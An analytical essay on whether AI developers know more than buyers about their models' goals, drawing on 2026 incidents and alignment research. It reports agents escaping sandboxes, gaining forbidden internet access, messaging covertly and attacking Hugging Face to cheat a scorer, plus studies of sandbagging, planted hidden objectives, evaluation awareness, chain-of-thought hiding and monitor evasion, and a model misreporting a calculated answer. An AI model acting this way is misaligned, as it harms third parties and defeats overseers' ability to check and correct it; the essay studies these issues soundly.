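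Reputation is also a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Suppose half of all developers never cause a disaster and the other half each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year. If a developer goes ten years without causing one, the chance that it is one of the safe ones rises only from 50% to 50.25%.

If the disaster happens, the most a developer can lose through its reputation is its future profits. Suppose these are worth 5,000, and that precautions costing 20 would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that wiped them out. The precautions would save the developer only 5 on average, so fear for its reputation would not be enough to make it take them. If the disaster would also do 100,000 of harm to other people, the precautions would save those people 100 on average. A far larger disaster might leave no customers to learn from it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing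 lists 93 pages of risks*, the AI developer Anthropic warned investors, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Even where reputation motivates developers, it may motivate the wrong work. Holmstrom points out that the rewards for impressing others can differ greatly from the value of what one produces. His example is students who work hard for grades in a world where what they study has no productive use. Suppose a developer can fund only one of two projects. One would halve the number of rude or careless answers, and the other would halve the chance of harmful goals without changing everyday behaviour. Only the first would improve the model's record. If the careless answers were a symptom of bad goals, removing them would also remove evidence that customers could have used.

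Holmstrom's managers also avoid projects that would reveal how able they are. On average, such a project does not change a manager's reputation, because the chance of looking better balances the chance of looking worse. A manager who dislikes risk would therefore rather avoid it, and may claim that he had no worthwhile project to propose. A cautious developer might decline a public test of its model's goals for the same reason, even if the test were free. Holmstrom adds that a manager who knows he is undervalued would accept a risky project to prove himself.

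### A reputation for candour and care

A developer might still earn a reputation on matters it knows more about than its buyers do, such as what its staff found and how much they checked before a release. Because a reputation for candour or care belongs to the company, it can outlast any one model.

Outsiders can judge candour when bad findings come to light through leaks, lawsuits or official inquiries. Suppose that half of all developers are candid and publish 90% of their bad findings, while the other half are secretive and publish 30%. If an inquiry turns up three bad findings and the developer had already published all of them, the chance that it is candid rises from 50% to about 96%. If the inquiry instead turns up a single finding that the developer had not published, the chance drops to 12.5%. Inquiries therefore tend to improve a candid developer's reputation and damage a secretive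 one's.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The break-in gave outsiders evidence of both kinds. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company saw models escaping their sandbox, a closed test environment, in late May and let the evaluation run. Publishing this counts in favour of OpenAI's candour, but letting the evaluation run counts against its care. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring during testing. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. Outsiders could draw conclusions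 about the company from this evidence without knowing the models' goals.

However, the developer controls much of the record that outsiders would need. In *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (July 27), Constantin reports that Hugging Face had asked for the agents' full execution traces, which are step-by-step logs of what they did, and that OpenAI had not agreed to provide them.

Candour may also be bad for business. A developer that reports ten problems can look worse than a rival that found twenty and reported none, unless customers allow for how much each company discloses. Even a developer that discloses everything it finds cannot warn customers about harmful goals it has failed to detect.

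### Did customers react to the incidents of 2026?

If reputation disciplines AI developers, some customers should have bought less from them after the incidents. The most useful figures come from Ramp, a payments company that tracks which American businesses pay each AI developer. The table shows the monthly change, in percentage points, in the share of businesses paying OpenAI and Anthropic. The July figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Ramp's August figures come from Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Ausgaben je Beschäftigtem sinken bei den größten Nutzern um 9,7 Prozent*, an article on a German business site. The September figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, and the October ones from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

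| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July | +0.23 | +1.1 |
| August | +0.09 | +0.34 |
| September | +1.12 | +0.25 |
| October | 0 | +1.1 |

Ramp revises its earlier figures, so the monthly changes do not add up to a reliable total.

OpenAI's weak July and August could be a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but the news came out only in the second half of July, and Ramp says OpenAI's growth had already been slowing for some months. September is harder to explain as customers punishing OpenAI, because the company published its account of the break-in in late August and then had its best month of the four. However, it also released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Anthropic is also an imperfect comparison, because it reported break-ins by its own models at the end of July.

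Spending figures are no clearer. Among the 1% of businesses that spend most on AI, spending per employee fell 9.7% in August. According to Mittelstand Cafe, Ramp pointed to summer holidays, price cuts and a shift towards cheaper models. The group's spending rose in September but stayed below its July peak. Ramp attributes the wider slowdown mainly to falling prices. Kharazian found that businesses spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's models in October than in September, and 0.5% more on Anthropic's.

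These measures could miss a reaction. About 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on the two developers, so a few large customers could cut their spending sharply without much effect on the share of businesses that pay. A customer could also keep paying but stop letting AI agents use its most sensitive systems. But customers who wanted to leave could probably have done so, since Ramp reports that switching between models is getting easier and that contracts with the two developers are not particularly restrictive.

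Demand for AI as a whole stayed strong. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September, and adoption had risen steadily since late 2022. These figures don't show whether customers switched developers.

Anthropic's accounts do not settle the question. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, which ended before the July disclosures. Anthropic tells investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, but companies routinely list such risks before selling shares, and the warning doesn't show that any customer has left. The filing's separate warning of "significant reputational harm" among customers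 concerns actions by the US government, such as an order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

No study found so far isolates the effect of the incidents on customers or revenue. A convincing one might compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before the disclosures with those whose contracts came up just after. Even if it found no effect, customers might have known about the incidents and renewed anyway. The agents at Hugging Face attacked a third party during a test, and a customer who cares only about her own losses has little reason to switch developers over harm to someone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that the filing contains little about the risks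 to people other than investors.

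## What can weights, training data and logs tell a developer about a model's goals?

A customer of an AI company usually has black-box access to a model, which means she can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The developer also has white-box access to the model's weights and activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input), and it holds the training data and the logs of how its own staff used the model. The developer is an informed seller if this information reveals the model's goals, whatever it tells its customers, but the two sides are symmetrically ignorant if the information reveals nothing about those goals. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 puts developers somewhere in between.

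### Training data and reward records

Training data can show what a model could have learned. A developer can search it for descriptions of harmful behaviour and, in reinforcement learning, where a scoring rule rewards some outputs over others, for episodes in which bad behaviour earned a high score. There is far too much for people to read, so developers use other models to screen it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the company automatically screened 15% of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. The company also summarised more than a million training transcripts and then summarised the summaries. This turned up a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning.

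A search like this can show that a bad habit occurred in training and whether it was rewarded. It is weaker evidence about goals because, as in the coin experiment, several goals can produce the same behaviour. The records also cover only the situations that came up in training.

### Checkpoints and further training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same test on each copy can show them when a behaviour appeared, but not why. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this with a small version of Olmo 3, an open model. A judge found at least weak signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 0.5% of its outputs before any training as an assistant, 3.7% after training on example conversations, and 2.5% after further training based on preferences between answers.

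Anthropic similarly asked successive snapshots of Opus 5 whether the company had the right to create the model, and the answers moved from approval towards disapproval and then partly back. Both comparisons track what a model writes, and its goals could change while its answers stayed the same. But training histories helped researchers predict small agents' preferences in unfamiliar environments, so large models' checkpoints may contain more information about goals than researchers can yet extract.

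A developer can test a model by training it further. If the model is hiding an ability, a small amount of training on correct answers may reveal it. Goals are harder to test this way because there is no equivalent of a correct answer to train on, and better behaviour after training does not prove better goals.

### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For example, they collect activations from honest and deceptive answers, find a pattern that separates the two, and look for that pattern in other activations. A probe detects only what its training examples cover, and it can wrongly flag harmless text that produces a similar pattern.

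A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by the kind of text that activates it, so they don't have to decide in advance what to look for. However, it is difficult to find the few features that matter among the thousands.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic had an AI investigator use one to examine transcripts from Opus 5. In one, the model was auditing expense claims and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the phrases "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the task mentioned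 a grader. The model's final report gave the double-counted total and left out the note.

This is real progress because the tool detected a consideration that was missing from the written reasoning and that fits what the model did next. But the tool can't yet identify the model's goals. Anthropic ran it largely on an early snapshot and on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so the results don't show how often such considerations occur in the released model. An internal reference to a grader also doesn't show whether the model was trying to please one. In another task, the tool returned the phrase "self-preservation" while the model was writing notes for its future sessions, but Anthropic points out that the descriptions were in the third person and did not express a wish to survive. With a real model, researchers have no independent knowledge of its goals to check such readings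 against.

### Chains of thought and internal logs

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can read this chain of thought in full, while customers often get only a summary or nothing. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 5 calculated 3,300 as the answer to an accounting question, but that was not among the options. Its chain of thought shows it trying to guess the answer key and deciding to omit a breakdown that would have exposed the mismatch. It answered 3,600 and presented this as the result of a calculation, so someone who saw only the answer could not have known that the model had calculated a different number.

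But a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and it found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary text. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

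Logs of internal use are valuable because most of the tasks are real. Anthropic monitored its own traffic with Opus 5 and found attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Few customers would notice behaviour that rare. A developer can also use old tasks to test a new model. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

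Monitors sometimes miss harmful behavior, however. When Anthropic instructed Opus 5 to complete a harmful side task without arousing suspicion, the model succeeded about 4–5% of the time, even though the monitor had access to its reasoning. Logs also cover only the situations staff have put the model in.

### What buyers and evaluators normally lack

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Who has it besides the developer |
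|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward records | What training taught or rewarded | Different goals can earn the same reward | Almost nobody, except for a few fully open models |
| Checkpoints and further training | When a behaviour appeared; some hidden abilities | Behaviour can change without goals changing, and the reverse | Users of open models; some customers can pay for limited further training |
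| Activations | Considerations the model does not write down | False alarms, and no answer key | Anyone, if the developer publishes the weights; otherwise almost nobody |
| Full chain of thought | Reasons for an answer | The model may omit some | Users of open models and some outside evaluators |
| Logs of internal use | Rare behaviour on real tasks | Covers only situations that have arisen | Nobody, though customers have logs of their own use |
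| The model's reports about itself | Dispositions the model can describe | May be mistaken or dishonest | Anyone who can use the model |

Outside evaluators usually have more access to a model than customers do, but less than the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 before release, with access to its full chain of thought and without the safety filters that customers encounter.

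### Audits of models with planted behaviours

To measure how well these sources work, researchers need models whose hidden dispositions they already know. So one team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found this objective, while the team with only black-box access did not. Such access seems to give developers a large advantage, but the advantage may be smaller for a goal that arose by accident. The training data in this study included documents describing the flaws, and an accidental goal might not come with a written description.

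*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test. Sandbagging means underperforming to conceal an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. The team could also give the models harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception, but they could not train the models. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three clean models and one of the two sandbaggers, and declared the other sandbagger the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but became unsure about the one they had caught, and they still suspected two of the three clean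 models.

Two of the five models were sandbaggers. The auditors flagged four models in the first phase and three in the second, but only one of the flagged models was a sandbagger each time. A flagged model was therefore slightly less likely to be a sandbagger than one picked at random, although with five models this could easily be bad luck. The auditors had better evidence from their probes but didn't trust it enough to rely on it. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers on many tasks, but the harmless oddities also set them off.

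Training the models gave the best results. A single correct example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the auditors ran out of time to try this on every task, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed part of the result only afterwards. Such training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

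In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the exercise thousands of times. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flattered users, for example, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions or withheld information from users who might harm animals. Few disclosed their behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

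| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from a program that tests models automatically | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gets the model to continue text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

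None of the white-box tools matched the best black-box ones. On the models that were easiest to audit, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on other models they made little difference or did harm. This was partly because the auditing agent failed to use what the tools found. For example, one model made impossible programming problems look solved by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

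The three best tools only work if the user can write part of the model's answer or run the model outside the chat format. Many commercial services allow neither, so a buyer can't conclude from these results that she could audit a model as well as its developer. Her position is closer to that of the agent with ordinary chat, which failed in nearly two runs out of three.

The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and a run could succeed even if the agent made nine wrong guesses. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned and an audit catches 58% of them. If the audit never flags a well-aligned model, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment to about 4.5%. If it flags half of the well-aligned models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8.5%, and a flag raises it only to about 11%.

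Access to training data made more difference in Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts on behalf of a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Five black-box techniques detected nothing unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then each technique succeeded in at most 17% of attempts.

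Lamerton and Roger then had another model rate samples of 100 training records for signs of trouble. When about one record in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, one of the top three was. These numbers are very small, and the planted records openly encouraged extreme acts, which made them easier to recognise than records that fostered a subtler goal. Even so, one suspicious record can be enough for a developer to start an investigation, while a customer has no training records to search.

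### Are planted behaviours a fair stand-in?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise in training. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours through brief extra training, which tends to change a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A goal that developed over a full training run might be spread more widely through them. Their auditing agent also worked from the premise that there was something to find, which someone examining a commercial model can't assume.

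In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues had a team try to defeat the auditors, and an ordinary training run has no such team. They also trained the models to underperform without having to reason their way to it, so the auditors could not catch such reasoning in a chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues think a model that did reason about sandbagging might be easier to detect, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

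These differences have opposing effects, and nobody knows how large they are, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how often an audit of a commercial model would succeed. Comparisons between kinds of access are more informative, but they also depend on how researchers trained the models. In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% on the hardest group of models to 51.3% on the easiest, and tools that helped auditors with the easiest models often hindered them with the hardest.

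Another problem is that many planted behaviours are habits rather than goals in a strict sense. A model that flatters everyone can be detected in a few conversations, but one with a long-term aim might have no habit that revealed it until an opportunity came up. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted is closer to the second case, and it is the one that black-box audits missed.

### When the training record misleads

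Even a developer that had read all its training data could misjudge what a model learned from it. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model eight selected questions on other subjects. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and in some it claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

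In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but for users who had asked for it for a security class. Training on these examples did not make the model broadly misaligned. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, and a developer would not have predicted it by searching the data for hostile or power-seeking text.

A model's activations can sometimes reveal what its training data did not make obvious. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature associated with toxic characters that became more active in misaligned models. Training these models on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. But the researchers already knew the models were misaligned when they looked for a cause.

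In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that traits can pass between models through data that look meaningless. They had a "teacher" model that favoured owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training. In another version, the teacher was misaligned. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time.

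This worked when the teacher and student were copies of the same original model, and usually failed otherwise. The numbers reflect small peculiarities of the teacher's weights, and training another copy of the original model on them pulls that copy's weights towards the teacher's. Lamerton and Roger cite such findings as a reason to expect that someone could craft training data that gets past screening.

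The finding matters because developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. The data might look fine to someone reading it, but they would have good reason to worry if they knew that the model that generated it later proved to be misaligned. Unlike customers, developers can keep track of which model generated the data and whether that model proved to be misaligned.

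### Tests that a model recognises

If a model can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), a clean test result is weaker evidence for both developers and customers, as *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. It is easy to count how often a model says it is being tested, but harder to count how often it recognises a test or acts on that recognition.

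Models seldom say that they might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested six open models on questions from an honesty benchmark, and a judge saw no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The UK AI Security Institute gave Opus 5 simulated research work, and the model mentioned that it might be in a test 9.8% of the time. But when the institute showed it pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and asked which was real, it was right 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, was right 72% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The institute said it could not be confident that good results in its tests represented how Opus 5 would behave in use, because the model might act on a suspicion without mentioning it.

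How often a model says it suspects a test is therefore a poor guide to how often it recognises one. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. Opus 5 voiced them less often than Sonnet 5, for reasons the company says are unclear. The drop is weak evidence that Opus 5 recognised fewer tests, because the institute found it better than its predecessors at telling real records from imitations, and the natural language autoencoder detected references to graders that the model never wrote down. OpenAI's system card for Astra also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests.

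More tests may not reveal a misaligned model if it can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, and that a misaligned model misbehaves in half the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it never recognised a test, twenty clean results would almost rule out misalignment. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each test, the same results would lower the chance of misalignment only to about 3.8%. If it recognised every test, the chance would stay at 10%.

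A developer with access to a model's activations can train a probe to find out whether they differ between tests and real use. It can also alter the pattern associated with being tested and see whether the model then behaves differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites experiments in which such alterations changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. A customer without the weights can do neither. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about whether the model is being tested, not that its behaviour depends on that information, and altering the pattern may affect other things too.

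### Is the model itself the informed party?

A model may have information about its own goals that neither its developer nor its buyer has. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economics of delegation to AI agents. In this framework, a principal hires an agent who knows things the principal does not. Under the paper's account of adverse selection, the agent has private information about its own type before it is hired. If a model has such information about its goals, its developer would be more like an employer assessing a job applicant than a dealer selling a car.

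Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, many readily described their planted behaviour when asked, which suggests that they had some access to their own dispositions. But the tool meant to make the models more honest often led them to report misalignment they did not have. Opus 5's answers often include a warning that it cannot introspect reliably. A model can also have a goal it cannot describe, as a chess program does.

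Unlike an applicant's thoughts, the information is also open to inspection. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can record the model's recent inputs, parameters and hidden reasoning, all of which Rauba and colleagues list among the things a principal can't see. It can also copy the model, run it a thousand times from the same starting point and change its weights to see what happens. The developer still can't interpret most of this information.

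The economic remedies may not work for AI models either. An employer can use a bonus to motivate employees because it knows they like money. To design an incentive for a model, a developer would need to know what the model values, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

### Knowing the goals and knowing the evidence

A developer can know more than its customers about a model's goals, or about how strong the evidence of those goals is. Knowledge about the evidence includes which tests the developer ran, which ones the model failed and what the developer trained it not to do.

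Developers seem to have a modest advantage over buyers in knowing a model's goals. Training data gave auditors information that conversation did not, and internal logs can expose behaviour too rare for a customer to see. But auditors with the weights of five models misjudged most of them, and the white-box tools in AuditBench added little. Developers can probably catch crude misalignment but not subtle misalignment, like the sellers in the three-grade example who recognised only the worst grade. Symmetric ignorance is a reasonable approximation for the narrower question of whether a model has a subtle goal that has never affected its behaviour.

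The developer's advantage in knowing the evidence is much larger, and it doesn't depend on reading a model's activations. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and that a test passes 99% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones. On the first attempt, 911 models pass, including 20 misaligned ones. Developers retrain the other 89, of which 80 are misaligned, until they pass. Retraining fixes the goals of 40 misaligned models and only teaches the other 40 to pass.

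All 1,000 models have now passed, and a buyer who knows only this should put the chance that any one of them is misaligned at 6%. The chance is about 2% for a model that passed first time and about 45% for one that failed first and was retrained. If an aligned model is worth 100 to the buyer and a misaligned one −50, she would pay up to 91 for a retrained model without knowing its history, but no more than about 33 if she knew it. The developer knows the history, so it is an informed seller even though it doesn't know whether this particular model is misaligned.

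Retraining does sometimes spoil a test in this way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on cheating but often stopped revealing the intention. A clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence if the developer has trained against bad ones, and a customer can't tell from reading it whether the developer has done so. Anthropic states that its alignment tests for Opus 5, except where marked, did not use tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training. This makes the results more informative, but outsiders can't check the claim.

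Anthropic also checked how well its published assessment matched what its staff knew. It gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a nearly finished draft. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentation in the claims it checked, but it found that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents. It also found that the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the text. A review by a company's own model is not independent, but this one found gaps that a customer could not have noticed by reading the draft.

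## How much did developers know about their own models in the incidents and releases of 2026?

In several incidents in 2026, AI models did things their developers had not authorised. The dates when the developers found out show how closely real developers resemble informed, partly informed or ignorant sellers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on July 19 led its staff to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. On July 20 they compared evidence with Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

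Until July 20, neither company had all the information. Hugging Face knew about the attack, and OpenAI had the records of the agents that carried it out but had not connected those records to the attack.

However, OpenAI had earlier warnings. It intended the agents to work separately, with restricted internet access or none. In May, some agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and by May 26 some had gained internet access they were not supposed to have. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time.

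On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared store. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

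Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI was partly ignorant of these signs and partly informed about them. Some employees knew more than six weeks before the attack that agents could get around their restrictions, but OpenAI states that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Economic models treat the seller as one person who either knows something or does not, but a large company's decision to sell or withhold an AI model can depend only on information that reaches the people making that decision.

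OpenAI also had relevant information that nobody had looked for. When it reviewed millions of training and testing records after the attack, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about as frequent, but its more serious forms had increased sharply. Training had reinforced some of this behaviour by rewarding it. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

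OpenAI therefore had information about its own model that it had not examined. It may have known no more than a buyer at that point, but unlike the buyer, it could examine that information whenever it chose.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

The Hugging Face attack happened during a hacking test, but an earlier incident arose from an ordinary research task. According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public areas of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics on June 18. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

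OpenAI reportedly learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on September 10. If so, OpenAI was as ignorant as its customers for at least six weeks. Then, for between ten days and six weeks, it knew more than its customers, including new buyers, about how its agents had behaved. OpenAI may not have been concealing the incident, since a company needs time to establish what happened before reporting it.

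OpenAI resembles the seller in Hwang's model, who starts out ignorant and learns in private. It gained this advantage by learning about something an agent had already done, which did not require a new way of inspecting its models.

Anthropic's position is harder to judge. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure shows that Anthropic knew by July 30, but not when it found out. It may have been an informed seller since April, or it may have been ignorant of the earliest break-in for at least three months, until the week of the disclosure.

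| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents gain unauthorised internet access | By May 26 | Around May 26, but only some staff | August |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare service | June 18 | August, reportedly | September 10, reportedly (Australian government) |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack); July 20–21 (whose agents) |
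| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 |

### Why the agents attacked

By the end of August, OpenAI knew in great detail what its agents had done to Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which is a judgement about the actions rather than the goals behind them.

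The early explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) on July 29, was that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. According to Fortune, OpenAI saw no malicious intent.

Outside investigators reached a somewhat different conclusion. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that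 the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
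| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to pick one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues caution that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not have time to check the classifications carefully, so their account differs from OpenAI's partly in emphasis. But both organisations had access to the agents' own reasoning and still described the main motive differently.

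### What an observer needs to know to infer a goal

The agents' behaviour made sense only given their mistaken belief about scoring. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into the target program. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce this data without a break-in. They kept looking for other ways to cheat because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an improperly obtained answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have achieved perfect scores by submitting this data. An observer unaware of the belief might have concluded that the agents wanted something other than a pass. In this case, their chains of thought showed the belief.

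Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information. This looks like concern for other agents, though some of the volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose.

Investigators can learn little about an agent's goals from an action unless they know what the agent thought it stood to lose. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an agent is equally likely to care only about its own score or to care about other agents' success as well. Among agents that still expect to pass, 5% of the first kind and 50% of the second volunteer for a risky experiment, so seeing one volunteer raises the chance that it cares about others from 50% to about 91%. Among agents that think they have already failed, 50% of the first kind and 60% of the second volunteer, so seeing one volunteer raises the chance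 only to about 55%.

The test also contributed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that behaves well when it can succeed honestly and cheats when it can't may have the same goal in both cases.

The agents respected some limits. When one asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person. Many also recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried. It is hard to describe this mixture as a single goal, and even harder to predict from it what the agents would do in a different situation.

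About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, though its safeguards were reduced for the test. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. That is reassuring for customers who use the standard product. But because the weights had not changed, the result suggests that the harmful behaviour depended heavily on the model's setup, and it doesn't show which other setups would bring the behaviour back.

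### What the investigators could not find out

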